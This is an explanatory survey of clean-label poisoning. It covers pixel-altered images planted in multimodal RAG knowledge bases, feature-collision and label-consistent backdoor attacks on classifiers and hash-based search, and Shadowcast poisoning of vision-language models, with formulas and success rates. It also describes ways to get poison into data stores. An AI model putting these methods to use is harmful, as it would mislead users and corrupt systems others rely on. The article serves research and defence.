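# Clean-label attacks on retrieval systems: altering images while stored text and labels stay the same

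## How does a retrieval system use stored images and text, and where can it be attacked?

In a clean-label attack, someone tries to corrupt an AI system using data whose labels or descriptions look correct to a person who checks them. The name comes from research on training, where an attacker adds correctly labelled but subtly altered examples to a model's training data. Researchers have since applied the idea to systems that search a store of images and text before answering a question. In the strictest form, the attacker slightly changes an image's pixels and leaves every stored caption alone. The change affects which images the system finds, and sometimes its answer.

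These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Facebook's AI research team introduced in 2020 (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). A language model by itself answers from what it learned in training, which has gaps and soon goes out of date, and it may fill the gaps with plausible but false information. In RAG, a retriever first searches a knowledge base, the store of texts or images, for entries that resemble the question. A generator, the model that writes the answer, then receives those entries along with the question. "Multimodal" versions store images as well as text.

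### From question to answer

Suppose an outdoor shop runs an assistant like this, and a customer asks, "What should I sleep in if it rains hard?" An embedding model has already converted each entry in the shop's catalogue into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar things have similar lists. Some embedding models, of which CLIP is the best known, handle both images and text, and place a photograph of a tent near the phrase "a tent". The same model embeds the customer's question, and the retriever compares that embedding with the one for each entry.

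The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one draws them as arrows:

$$\cos(q,e)=\frac{q\cdot e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides that sum by the lengths of the two arrows, so the score depends only on their directions. For example, doubling every number in an embedding leaves its score unchanged. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

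Here is a ranking with invented embeddings of three numbers each. The question has the embedding (3, 4, 0), whose length is 5.

| Entry | Embedding | Calculation | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a mountain tent | (4, 3, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 | 1 |
| Photo of a beach shelter | (0, 5, 0) | 20 / (5 × 5) | 0.80 | 2 |
| Photo of a camping stove | (0, 3, 4) | 12 / (5 × 5) | 0.48 | 3 |

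The retriever returns the top *k* entries, and the system's designer chooses *k*. With *k* = 1, the generator receives only the tent entry.

Now let the seller of the beach shelter alter the product photo so that its embedding moves from (0, 5, 0) to (2, 5, 0). The new score is 26 / (5 × 5.39), or about 0.97, and the shelter overtakes the tent. Its caption still reads "beach shelter", which is still true. (Attackers usually hold such an alteration within a perturbation budget, a cap on how far any pixel value may move.)

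Real embeddings are much longer. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores 2,048 numbers for each of about 30 million images. An exact comparison with every entry would take too long at that size, so the system uses a faster approximate search. Other retrievers keep many short embeddings per image, one for each small patch, and score the image by adding up the best match for each piece of the question. Wang and colleagues rejected that method because it needs too much storage. They estimated that the index would take up roughly 6.5 terabytes, compared with 120 gigabytes for one embedding per image.

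Many systems also rerank the results before passing them to the generator. In the system tested in *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), the retriever picks, for example, five candidates. A second model, the reranker, then uses each image and its caption to score the image's relevance to the question. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes", and only the top one or two candidates are kept. The reranker can therefore still reject an altered image that the retriever selected.

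### What the retriever searches and what the generator receives

Altered pixels can do harm only where a model processes them, so the risk depends heavily on how the retrieval system is designed. Four designs are common.

| Design | The retriever compares the question with | The generator receives | Can altered pixels change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared embedding space | the image | the image, with or without its caption | Yes |
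| Machine-written captions | the caption | the image in some systems, the text in others | Only by changing what the captioning model writes |
| Fused pairs | image and text in a single embedding | usually both | Yes, though the text also counts |
| Page screenshots | a picture of the page | a picture of the page | Yes |

The shop above uses a shared embedding space, as do Ha and colleagues. Every image in their system has a caption, but the retriever scores only the image, and the generator then receives both. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same search method but gives the generator only the image.

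In caption search, a model describes each image once, when the image enters the store, and the retriever searches these descriptions as ordinary text. Liang and colleagues also tested a pipeline like this, which uses the caption only to find the image and doesn't pass the caption to the generator. In *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) examined a system in which a written summary replaces the image in both retrieval and generation. An altered image affects such a system only if it changes the words of the summary.

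The summaries that provide this protection also drop layout and exact figures. On 40 questions about one company's earnings calls, Lumer and colleagues found that direct image search beat summary search by 13 percentage points on mean average precision, a measure of how near the top the relevant documents rank. The test was small, and the two methods used different embedding models, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

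In a fused design, an image and its text together produce one embedding. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that combine an image with text, such as a photograph of the White House and "Which building is shown in the attached photo?" The retriever finds the three most similar image-text pairs, and the generator receives both the image and the text from each.

*Pix2Evidence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines images of Wikipedia pages with machine-made transcriptions of their text and measures what each contributes. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the system scored 73.4% when the retriever and generator both had images and text, and 69.0% when both had only images. It scored 71.9% when the retriever had both but the generator had only the transcription. Text accounts for much of the system's accuracy on questions like these, but it scored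 highest when both stages had images as well.

Screenshot systems store pictures of document pages instead of text. They match the question against the pictures, and the generator reads the answer from the page. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) attacked systems of this type in *One Pic is All it Takes*. Developers first built these systems for PDF files, and Wang and colleagues have since scaled the design up to 7 million Wikipedia articles. Their system answered 78.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly, against 71.6% for the better of two systems that extract the text from the same pages. If results like these hold up, more systems will take their evidence from page images alone.

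Many systems mix these designs. The survey *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025) describes hybrids that search page images and extracted text separately and then combine the two similarity scores. An altered image must therefore score high enough to offset any weak match between its text and the query.

### Who can put an entry in the knowledge base?

Data poisoning corrupts an AI system through the data it relies on. In its older form, the attacker tampers with training data, and clean-label poisoning is one variety of this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists clean-label poisoning under attacks on predictive systems, such as image classifiers, but not under attacks on generative ones. Poisoning a knowledge base, by contrast, does not change any model. The attacker needs no access to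 a model's internal weights, as Mu and colleagues point out, only a way to add a few entries to the store.

An attacker can get malicious content into a retrieval system's database in several ways. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) name three: editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news or a malicious website that a crawler will collect, and using insider access to a company's private documents. They cite an earlier study's conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Ha and colleagues describe another, in which a dishonest seller uploads an altered product image or caption to influence a shopping assistant.

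Wikipedia and some other public sites have people who review images and descriptions. Liu, Yuan and colleagues give this as the reason for clean labels, because a reviewer will notice a picture that does not fit its description. The index that Wang and colleagues use accepts new entries without a rebuild so that it can take in each day's news, and a poisoned page would become searchable just as quickly.

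These studies mostly let the attacker add entries but not change existing ones. Ha and colleagues explicitly rule out changes, while Shereen and colleagues allow for an insider who can modify documents. The attacks involve few entries, with Zou and colleagues adding five texts per question and Shereen and colleagues adding a single image.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, has a separate entry for this problem. In *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, it warns that flaws in how systems generate, store or retrieve embeddings let attackers inject content and manipulate outputs. The category stayed on the 2026 list, alongside data and model poisoning, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

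### The two conditions for changing an answer

Getting an entry into the store achieves nothing by itself. Zou and colleagues, who worked with text alone, first framed the attack as a single optimisation problem, in which the attacker chooses malicious texts so that the system gives the attacker's answer to as many target questions as possible. Because that problem is very hard to solve directly, they split it into two conditions that each malicious entry *p* should meet for a question *q* and a desired false answer *a*.

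$$\text{Retrieval: } p\in \mathrm{Top}_k(q)\qquad\qquad \text{Generation: } G(q,\{p\})=a$$

The retrieval condition requires *p* to be among the top *k* entries, so fewer than *k* others may score higher. Liu, Yuan and colleagues set a stricter condition, that every malicious pair must outscore every genuine one. They inject five pairs per question and their retriever returns three, so if the attack fully succeeds, the generator receives no genuine evidence.

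The generation condition requires the generator *G* to give the false answer when *p* is the only entry it receives. Zou and colleagues reason that an entry that works alone will probably also work alongside others. This isn't guaranteed, since genuine entries retrieved with *p* may influence the answer more.

Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. A text that only repeats the question would rank very high but give the generator no information to answer with. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each malicious text in two parts, one to match the question and one to carry the false claim. They added five such texts per question to 2,681,468 genuine ones, without any access to the retriever. With the language models of 2024, this produced the false answer for 97% of target questions from a standard set.

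Shereen and colleagues restate both conditions for images. With images, though, an attack that meets the retrieval condition can do damage even if it fails the generation condition. In the beach shelter example, the altered photo ranks first, but the generator receives an accurate caption and a picture that plainly shows a beach shelter, so it may well reply that the shop has nothing suitable. The seller doesn't get a false recommendation, but the customer still loses the right answer, because with *k* = 1 the tent never reaches the generator.

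### Measuring success, and what the attacker knows

Researchers score the two conditions separately. The retrieval success rate, or ASR-R, is broadly the share of target questions for which the retriever returns the attacker's entry. The answer success rate, or ASR-G, describes how often, or how closely, the generator gives the attacker's answer, and here the studies part ways:

- Liang and colleagues hand the poisoned image straight to the generator and count the attacker's answers, whether or not the retriever would have found the image. They report a separate end-to-end rate for questions on which both steps succeed.
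- Liu, Yuan and colleagues run the whole system and have another model, GPT-4o, judge whether each reply matches the attacker's answer.
- Shereen and colleagues do not count at all. They average the similarity between the embedding of the reply and that of the attacker's answer, with 1 for a word-for-word match.

A score of 0.75 in the work of Shereen and colleagues therefore does not mean that three in four answers were false. Separate success rates for retrieval and generation also don't show how often both succeed on the same question. If an attack scores 80% on retrieval and 75% on generation when the experimenter supplies the image, both could succeed on anywhere from 55% to 75% of questions, depending on how much the failures overlap. Ha and colleagues measure much the same things but call them recall of the poisoned entry and accuracy with respect to the attacker's answer.

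The retrieval rate also depends on the size of the store, because an altered image competes with more images in a larger one. Liang and colleagues repaint a visible detail of a relevant picture, without a pixel budget. Their retrieval rate with one CLIP retriever fell from 88.65% among 1,000 other images to 66.75% among 30,000.

Results depend just as heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can inspect the model under attack and calculate which change to an image will raise its score, while a black-box attacker cannot. A RAG system contains several models, and papers differ on which ones these terms cover. Zou and colleagues use "white-box" to mean access to the retriever only, and their attacker never has access to the generator. Shereen and colleagues use it to mean access to both the retriever and the generator. Ha and colleagues test several levels, from no access up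 to full access to the retriever, reranker and generator.

White-box access to a retriever is plausible because many systems use public embedding models. Shereen and colleagues counted 7.2 million downloads of one version of CLIP in one month of 2025. *PIXELRAG* and *Pix2Evidence* both fine-tune the same off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, on their own data. An outsider could not inspect the finished retriever in either system but could download the original model and use it to prepare altered images. The attack would then depend on transfer, which means that an image altered using one model also succeeds against another.

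## How can correctly labelled training data corrupt a model?

An image classifier learns from images with labels such as "dog" or "fish". Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an image, until its answers match the labels. Anyone who can add training examples can therefore influence what the classifier learns, most directly by adding images with false labels.

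### Label flipping

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake one particular photo of a fish, the target, for a dog. If the attacker controls the labels, adding just the target to the training data, labelled "dog", may be enough. Large networks can memorise individual examples, so the trained classifier will probably repeat the false label when given that photo.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes this attack and its main weakness, which is that the attacker often doesn't control the labels. In many projects a human reviewer or an outside service assigns them, and a reviewer will label a picture of a fish "fish". The attacker then needs a way to do the same damage with correct labels.

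### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues' method starts with an ordinary photo of a dog, called the base. The attacker changes its pixels so slightly that it still looks like a dog, and a reviewer correctly labels it "dog". But inside the network, the altered photo has almost the same representation as the photo of the target fish.

This is possible because a classifier works in two stages. Most of its layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, much like an embedding. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of the features and picks a class. With two classes, this is equivalent to dividing the feature space with a flat boundary, with dogs on one side and fish on the other. The last layer receives only the features, not the pixels that people judge.

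The altered photo, or poison, is the image *x* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert_2^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert_2^2$$

Here *t* is the target, *b* is the base, and *f* is all the layers before the last. The left-hand term is the squared distance between the features of the altered photo and those of the target. It is zero when the features coincide, hence the name "feature collision". The right-hand term is the squared distance between the pixels of the altered photo and those of the original dog photo, and it keeps the picture looking like a dog. A larger β makes the picture look more like a dog but makes the collision less exact.

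To find such an image, the attacker alternates two steps, up to 1,000 times in the main experiment. The first changes every pixel slightly to bring the image's features closer to the target's. The second moves each pixel part of the way back to its original value. For example, if a pixel started at 100, the first step raised it to 110, and the step size multiplied by β is 0.25, the second step changes it to (110 + 0.25 × 100) / 1.25 = 108. Shafahi and colleagues also tried replacing the right-hand term with a hard limit, so that no pixel value could move by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. This worked equally well, and most later attacks use a limit of this kind.

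The victim then trains on the poison. At first, the classifier mistakes the poison for a fish because of its features. If only the last layer can change, training can correct this error only by moving the boundary until the poison falls on the dog side. The target has nearly the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too. Nothing in training prevents this, because the target isn't among the training examples.

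In a small example with invented numbers, each image has two features, *a* and *b*, and a positive score means "dog". Before poisoning, the last layer computes the score as 13*a*. Afterwards it computes 12*a* + 5*b*, which rotates the decision boundary by about 23 degrees.

| Image | Features (*a*, *b*) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (3, 1) | 39, dog | 41, dog |
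| Ordinary fish | (−3, 1) | −39, fish | −31, fish |
| Poison, labelled "dog" | (−1, 3) | −13, fish | 3, dog |
| Target fish | (−1.1, 3.1) | −14.3, fish | 2.3, dog |

The ordinary images keep their classes, so a routine accuracy test would show nothing unusual.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network that had already learned general visual features. They retrained only its last layer, on 900 photos of dogs and 900 of fish plus one poison. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always succeeded. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the network's weights. The last layer also had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to learn from, so it could fit every example, including the poison. Shafahi and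 colleagues say that a perfect success rate is not possible in general.

The attack is much harder when retraining can change every layer, because it can then correct the network's features without moving the decision boundary. Shafahi and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. They altered a frog image so that it lay close to a target aeroplane image in feature space. Retraining moved the frog back among the other frogs, while the aeroplane stayed where it was.

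To overcome this, they used about 50 poison images, each made from a different base photo with a faint copy of the target blended in at up to 30% opacity. The network could not easily separate the target from all the poisons at once, and the target's features moved into the wrong class. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the aim was to get a bird classified as a dog.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) later retested several such attacks under the same conditions. In a close copy of its original set-up, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time. This fell to 51% when the victim used data augmentation, which routinely involves randomly flipping and cropping training images. They also found that some supposedly clean poisons were visibly altered. Without a hard limit on pixel changes, feature collision had made one picture of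 a cat unrecognisable.

### Backdoors with correct labels

Feature collision affects one image the attacker chose in advance, while a backdoor affects any image that carries a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner. In the standard version of a backdoor attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on a random selection of training images and labels them all "bird". Most of these labels are false, so the trigger is the only thing the images share that predicts the label, and the network learns to associate it with birds. About 75 such images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 are enough.

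In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) asked whether the false labels were necessary. They first stamped the trigger only on images that belonged to the chosen class. Even with the trigger on a quarter of that class's training images, the attack had a success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can already learn to label a photo of a bird from its wings and beak, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

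Their solution was to make the bird itself harder to learn. Before adding the trigger, they altered each photo as follows:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;L(x',y,\theta)$$

The loss *L* measures how badly a classifier with weights θ does on an image *x′* whose true label is *y*. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the loss, but the attacker keeps the weights of a separately trained classifier fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, keeping it within a distance ε of the original photo. The attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps and returns it to the permitted range after each one.

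The altered image still looks like a bird to a person and is still labelled "bird", but its features suggest another class to a network in training. The trigger becomes the most reliable clue to the label, so the network learns to depend on it. After training, an attacker can add the trigger to a picture of a ship and make the network classify it as a bird.

Turner and colleagues checked this explanation by tracking the loss on the poisoned images during training. The loss was low with the trigger in place but stayed high throughout when they removed the trigger. The network had evidently not learned to recognise these images by their content.

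Adding a little random noise to the poisoned images strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a network trained on images with no recognisable content learns to use the trigger only when an image has no other useful features. This association is too weak to work when the trigger appears on a clear picture of something else.

With the altered photos, 75 poisoned images gave a success rate above 50% on half the classes. The limit on the changes was small, equivalent to about 5 units out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. However, the trigger was a plainly visible black-and-white pattern, which a reviewer could have noticed even though the labels were correct. With a fainter trigger and data augmentation, the attack needed at least 300 poisoned images, also correctly labelled.

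### From classifiers to image search

Researchers soon applied the idea to image search systems that use deep hashing. A hashing network turns each image into a short code, typically of 16 to 64 bits, by keeping only the sign of each number in its output. The system compares codes by Hamming distance, the number of positions where they differ. For example, the codes (+1, +1, −1, +1) and (+1, −1, −1, +1) have a distance of 1. The codes take up little space and are quick to compare. The network learns to give similar codes to images with the same label and dissimilar codes to images from different classes.

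In a backdoored search system, a normal query returns normal results, but a query image containing the trigger returns pictures of the attacker's chosen class, such as an advertiser's product on a shopping site. *BadHash* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is harder than fooling a classifier. A classifier gives the wrong answer as soon as an image crosses a boundary, but a search engine returns a ranked list of the nearest images, so the triggered query has to land well inside the target class's cluster of codes.

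Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning*, adapted the method of Turner and colleagues to this setting and called the result CIBA. They found that ordinary adversarial changes move photos of yurts, say, far from their original codes, but tend to move them together. The network can then still learn one compact code for the altered yurts without using the trigger. Their "confusing perturbations" therefore also drive the altered images away from one another. For *M* images with pixel changes η and hash codes *h*, the attacker maximises:

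$$\lambda\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}d_H\big(h(x_i+\eta_i),\,h(x_j+\eta_j)\big)}_{\text{distance from one another}}+(1-\lambda)\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}d_H\big(h(x_i+\eta_i),\,h(x_i)\big)}_{\text{distance from the originals}}$$

In the main experiments λ was 0.8, which put most of the weight on spreading the images out. No pixel value could change by more than 0.032 of the full range, or about 8/255. Once the yurt images are scattered, the trigger is the only feature the network can use to give them similar codes, as their shared label requires.

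Gao and colleagues poisoned 60 of about 10,000 training images, or 0.6%, in each of three standard photo collections. Their measure, t-MAP, is the usual score for ranked search results, except that it counts the attacker's class as the right answer. These are the scores for triggered queries with 64-bit codes:

| What the attacker added to the training images | ImageNet | Places365 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
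| Nothing | 20.4% | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| Trigger only | 53.2% | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Trigger and ordinary adversarial changes | 73.2% | 83.6% | 49.7% |
| Trigger and confusing perturbations | 77.7% | 93.2% | 59.0% |

Accuracy on normal queries stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the unpoisoned system. Confusing perturbations worked better than ordinary adversarial changes in every collection, though by less than five points on ImageNet. Much of the effect came from the trigger, a patch 24 pixels wide that Gao and colleagues optimised to move any image towards the target class.

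The patch is also easy to see. In a test with yurts as the target class, Gao and colleagues faded it in the training images until it was almost invisible, and the best score fell from 66.8% to 41.2%.

BadHash uses a generator network to make subtle changes specific to each poisoned image, rather than adding the same patch to all of them. The attacker first picks a different class to cause confusion, and a helper network produces a representative hash code for it. The generator then alters the image to move its hash code towards that one while keeping the picture close to the original. Another network, trained to tell generated images from real ones, pushes the results to look natural. The hashing network learns to treat the generator's changes as a sign of the target class, and the attacker later activates the backdoor by running a query image through the same generator.

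Hu and colleagues poisoned less than 1% of the training data and reached a t-MAP of 91.2% on ImageNet and 77.1% on MS-COCO. Turner and colleagues' attack scored 61.3% and 38.3% in the same test. The poisons also transferred to other networks, but the scores ranged from about 22% to 98% depending on the combination. In Gao and colleagues' own comparison on ImageNet, CIBA was slightly ahead, at 66.8% to 63.1%, so the ranking of the two seems to depend on the set-up.

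Researchers disagree about whether BadHash is a clean-label attack. Hu and colleagues define it as one that leaves every label unchanged, but *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) classes it as a dirty-label attack. That paper also introduces an attack on hashing that needs no trigger. The poisoned training images cause the model to give certain unaltered query photos codes close to that of a malicious image, so an innocent user could retrieve that image with an ordinary photo.

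### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer in sentences, so their training examples pair images with text. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied feature collision to these models in *Shadowcast*. In one test, they wanted a model to describe photos of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. They altered photos of Biden, within a budget of 8/255, until their features resembled those of Trump photos, and paired them with text that truthfully named Biden. Training on these pairs linked the name "Biden" to features that new photos of Trump also have.

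Unlike a classifier's label, the text is written by the attacker. Xu and colleagues used one model to caption each photo and another to rewrite the caption, stressing the desired idea, so the image and text still matched.

They added the poisons to 3,500 clean pairs and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model. With 50 poisons, or 1.4% of the data, the model gave the wrong name for over 95% of new Trump photos. In a similar test, it mistook a car's engine warning light for its low-fuel light over 80% of the time. As in the experiment with dogs and fish, the part of the model that turns images into features stays fixed during fine-tuning, so training can't undo the collision by changing those features. This probably helps explain why so few poisons were enough.

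Xu and colleagues also tried to change the opinions in the model's output, for example by training it to describe junk food as healthy. Another test, which aimed to make the model describe video games as good for physical health, is harder to interpret because the unpoisoned model already described them that way for about half the photos. Poisoned images made with a different vision-language model from the one under attack generally still worked, but less well.

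### Where training-time attacks stand in 2026

Feature collision is now one of the weaker methods. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two later methods on CIFAR-10, using 500 poisons among 50,000 images and perturbation budgets of 8/255 to 22/255. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded in 15–35% of trials. Bullseye Polytope, which places poisons around the target in feature space so that the target lies near their centre, succeeded in 95–100%.

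During training, each example shifts the model's weights. In gradient matching, the attacker alters correctly labelled images so that together they shift the weights in a direction similar to the one the target image would if it had a false label. The attack succeeded in 75–100% of trials, even though the victim trained every layer from scratch.

These rates don't hold for every dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in only 30% of trials, with half as many poisons among twice as many images. Han and colleagues also cut the success rates of all three attacks on CIFAR-10 to 5% or less by comparing the training images with 22 that an expert had checked. But two of the 22 had to be confirmed poisons, so the defender must already have caught some. The same defence was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, whose triggers still worked on 13–46%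 of test images.

Backdoors now need far fewer images. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned just 20 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.04% of the training set, with a budget of 10/255, and their trigger succeeded 95.72% of the time. With a single poisoned image, it succeeded 74.41% of the time. Under the same limits, the attack of Turner and colleagues succeeded 0.57% of the time, although it was designed for more images and a more visible trigger. These results give reason to doubt the claim in *HalluProbe* (2026) that clean-label backdoors, while stealthier, are generally weaker than mislabelled ones.

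Other conditions make the attack harder. When Yang and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, a newer type of network, from scratch on the same 20 poisons, success fell to 35.77%. On larger photos from 100 ImageNet classes, they reached 83.76%, but had to poison 40% of the target class and raise the budget to 16/255. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) extends clean-label backdoors to training images made by generative models.

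It is feasible to get poisoned images into a large training set. Han and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned web images, by buying expired domains that the dataset links to. The attacker must still wait for someone to train a model on those images, which isn't necessary when attacking a knowledge base.

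## What does "clean label" mean when the target is a database?

A poisoned entry in a knowledge base takes effect as soon as the system indexes it, which means computing its embedding and adding it to the entries the retriever searches. *ToxicRAG* (2026) points out that, unlike conventional data poisoning, this doesn't require retraining a model.

The damage is also narrower than that of a backdoor planted during training, which is present wherever the trained model is used. A poisoned entry can affect an answer only if the retriever returns it for that question. In the outdoor shop, the altered photo of the beach shelter can't affect the answer to a question about stoves unless it is in the top *k* for that question. Nor does it affect another shop that runs the same models on its own catalogue.

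Training-time poison is hard to remove. Han and colleagues note that its effects on a model can be long-lasting, and deleting the poisoned examples after training does not restore the weights. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model without them. "Unlearning" methods, which need less computation, try to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. However, *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", describes tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which these methods often failed to remove the behaviour that poisoned examples had caused. By contrast, an operator who deletes a poisoned knowledge base entry and its embedding stops the attack from the next search onwards. The operator still has to find the entry and any copies, and deletion does not correct answers people have already received.

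Specialists disagree about whether this is poisoning, since the attack doesn't change any model. The NIST taxonomy (2025) defines poisoning as an attack on the training stage. It classifies knowledge base poisoning as indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants material in a resource that the model consults. *ToxicRAG* distinguishes the two, because the texts it plants contain false statements but no instructions. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both false statements and planted instructions. An altered stored image also has much in common with an evasion attack, in which someone fools a finished model with a doctored input, but here the attacker plants the input in advance and it reaches the model through someone else's question.

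### What takes the place of the label

A class label comes from a fixed list, such as the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Images in a knowledge base often come with captions, product descriptions, tags or medical reports instead, and a page screenshot may have no separate text at all.

A stored caption does a different job from a training label. A classifier learns to output the label and never receives it as input once training is finished. A caption often goes straight to the generator as evidence, so one false caption can give the generator a false answer to repeat. Captions are also harder to check than labels. A reviewer can confirm the word "dog" by looking at the picture, but a picture of a building can't show whether the caption gives the right year of completion.

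Even in research on training, definitions of "clean label" vary a little. NIST uses the term for attacks in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file, but antivirus software or some other outside process labels it. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, instead call a backdoor clean-label if the examples that receive the trigger already belonged to the attacker's chosen class. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker might add the trigger to a hateful tweet and label the tweet harmless, which a reviewer could notice.

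In training, these definitions usually cover the same attacks, because an honest labeller produces labels that look right. With a knowledge base, they can cover different attacks, because the person who uploads an image often writes its caption too. An attacker can therefore write the whole caption and still make it match the image.

Liu and colleagues use the term in this looser way in *Poisoned-MRAG*. They call an image-text pair clean-label if the image and text agree, even though the attacker wrote the text to support a false answer. Such a pair would not meet NIST's definition. "Matched-pair attack" is a clearer name for this case, and "text-unchanged attack" can then refer to the strict case, where the attacker alters only pixels.

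Caption search comes closest to the malware example, because the system itself writes the captions.

### One building, three attacks

Suppose a visitor uploads a photo of the White House and asks which building it shows. An attacker wants the answer to be "Buckingham Palace". The retriever here compares only images, and the generator receives the top-ranked entry with its caption.

| Entry | Stored image | Stored caption | Who wrote the caption | Does the caption fit? |
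|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | The White House | "The White House, Washington" | A contributor | Yes |
| Dirty-label | The White House | "Buckingham Palace, London" | The attacker | No |
| Matched-pair | Buckingham Palace, with slightly altered pixels | "Buckingham Palace, London" | The attacker | Yes |
| Text-unchanged | Buckingham Palace, with slightly altered pixels | "Buckingham Palace, London" | A contributor, before the attack | Yes |

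The dirty-label entry doesn't need an altered image. It contains a real photo of the White House, so it ranks high when the query is another photo of the White House, and its false caption supplies the wrong information. Anyone who knows either building can see the mistake.

The caption in the matched pair is accurate. The attacker has altered the photo of Buckingham Palace so that its embedding lies close to those of White House photos, and the caption misleads only because the retriever returns it for the wrong building. A reviewer who compares the picture with the caption would find no mismatch.

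The text-unchanged entry looks exactly the same in the store, but the attacker had fewer options. An attacker who writes the caption can phrase it as a direct answer to the expected question, while one who can alter only pixels has to find an entry whose accurate caption happens to give the desired wrong answer. If the caption reads "Day three of our holiday", the altered photo may still push the right entry out of the results, but the caption contains no name for the generator to repeat, so the picture alone would have to mislead it.

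An image and its caption can also match and both be false. Ha and colleagues first write a false caption, for instance about a red Eiffel Tower, and then generate a picture to match. A check that only compares image and text will pass this entry, though a reviewer who knows the tower would not.

Not every reviewer can make that judgement. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) slightly alter medical images and rewrite the reports stored with them, for example by changing the diagnosis from viral pneumonia to pulmonary edema, which can look similar on a scan. The new report is strictly a wrong label, but the attack depends on it looking correct to anyone but a specialist.

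### What published attacks alter

The strict case predates multimodal RAG. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) describes two ways to attack a system that ranks stored images by their similarity to a query image. A "candidate attack" alters a stored image to raise or lower its rank, while a "query attack" alters the query image instead. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) applies the same distinction to product search by image, where a fair system should rank products by how closely they resemble the shopper's picture.

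Liu and Larson brought two similar attacks, INSA and EXPA, to recommender systems in 2021. *VENOMREC* (2026) describes both as altering only the product's image. INSA changes the image to raise the product's predicted appeal across all users. EXPA moves the image's features towards those of a "hook" product that the system already shows to many people.

Changing pixels was enough in all these cases because the attacker only wanted a different rank. An attacker targeting RAG usually wants a false answer as well, and the easiest way to supply one is to write it as text. Most attacks on multimodal RAG therefore alter text, and some alter pixels too. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) relies on text the most and leaves every image unchanged. *HV-Attack* (2025) instead alters the image that the user submits and leaves the knowledge base unchanged.

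| What the attacker alters | Study | What happens to the stored text | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pixels | *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, candidate attack | The ranking uses images only | Text-unchanged |
| Stored pixels | INSA and EXPA, described in *VENOMREC* | It stays the same | Text-unchanged |
| Stored pixels | Shereen and colleagues, optimised page image | The store holds only page images | Text-unchanged |
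| Stored pixels and stored text | Liu and colleagues, "clean-label" version | The attacker writes text that fits the image | Matched-pair |
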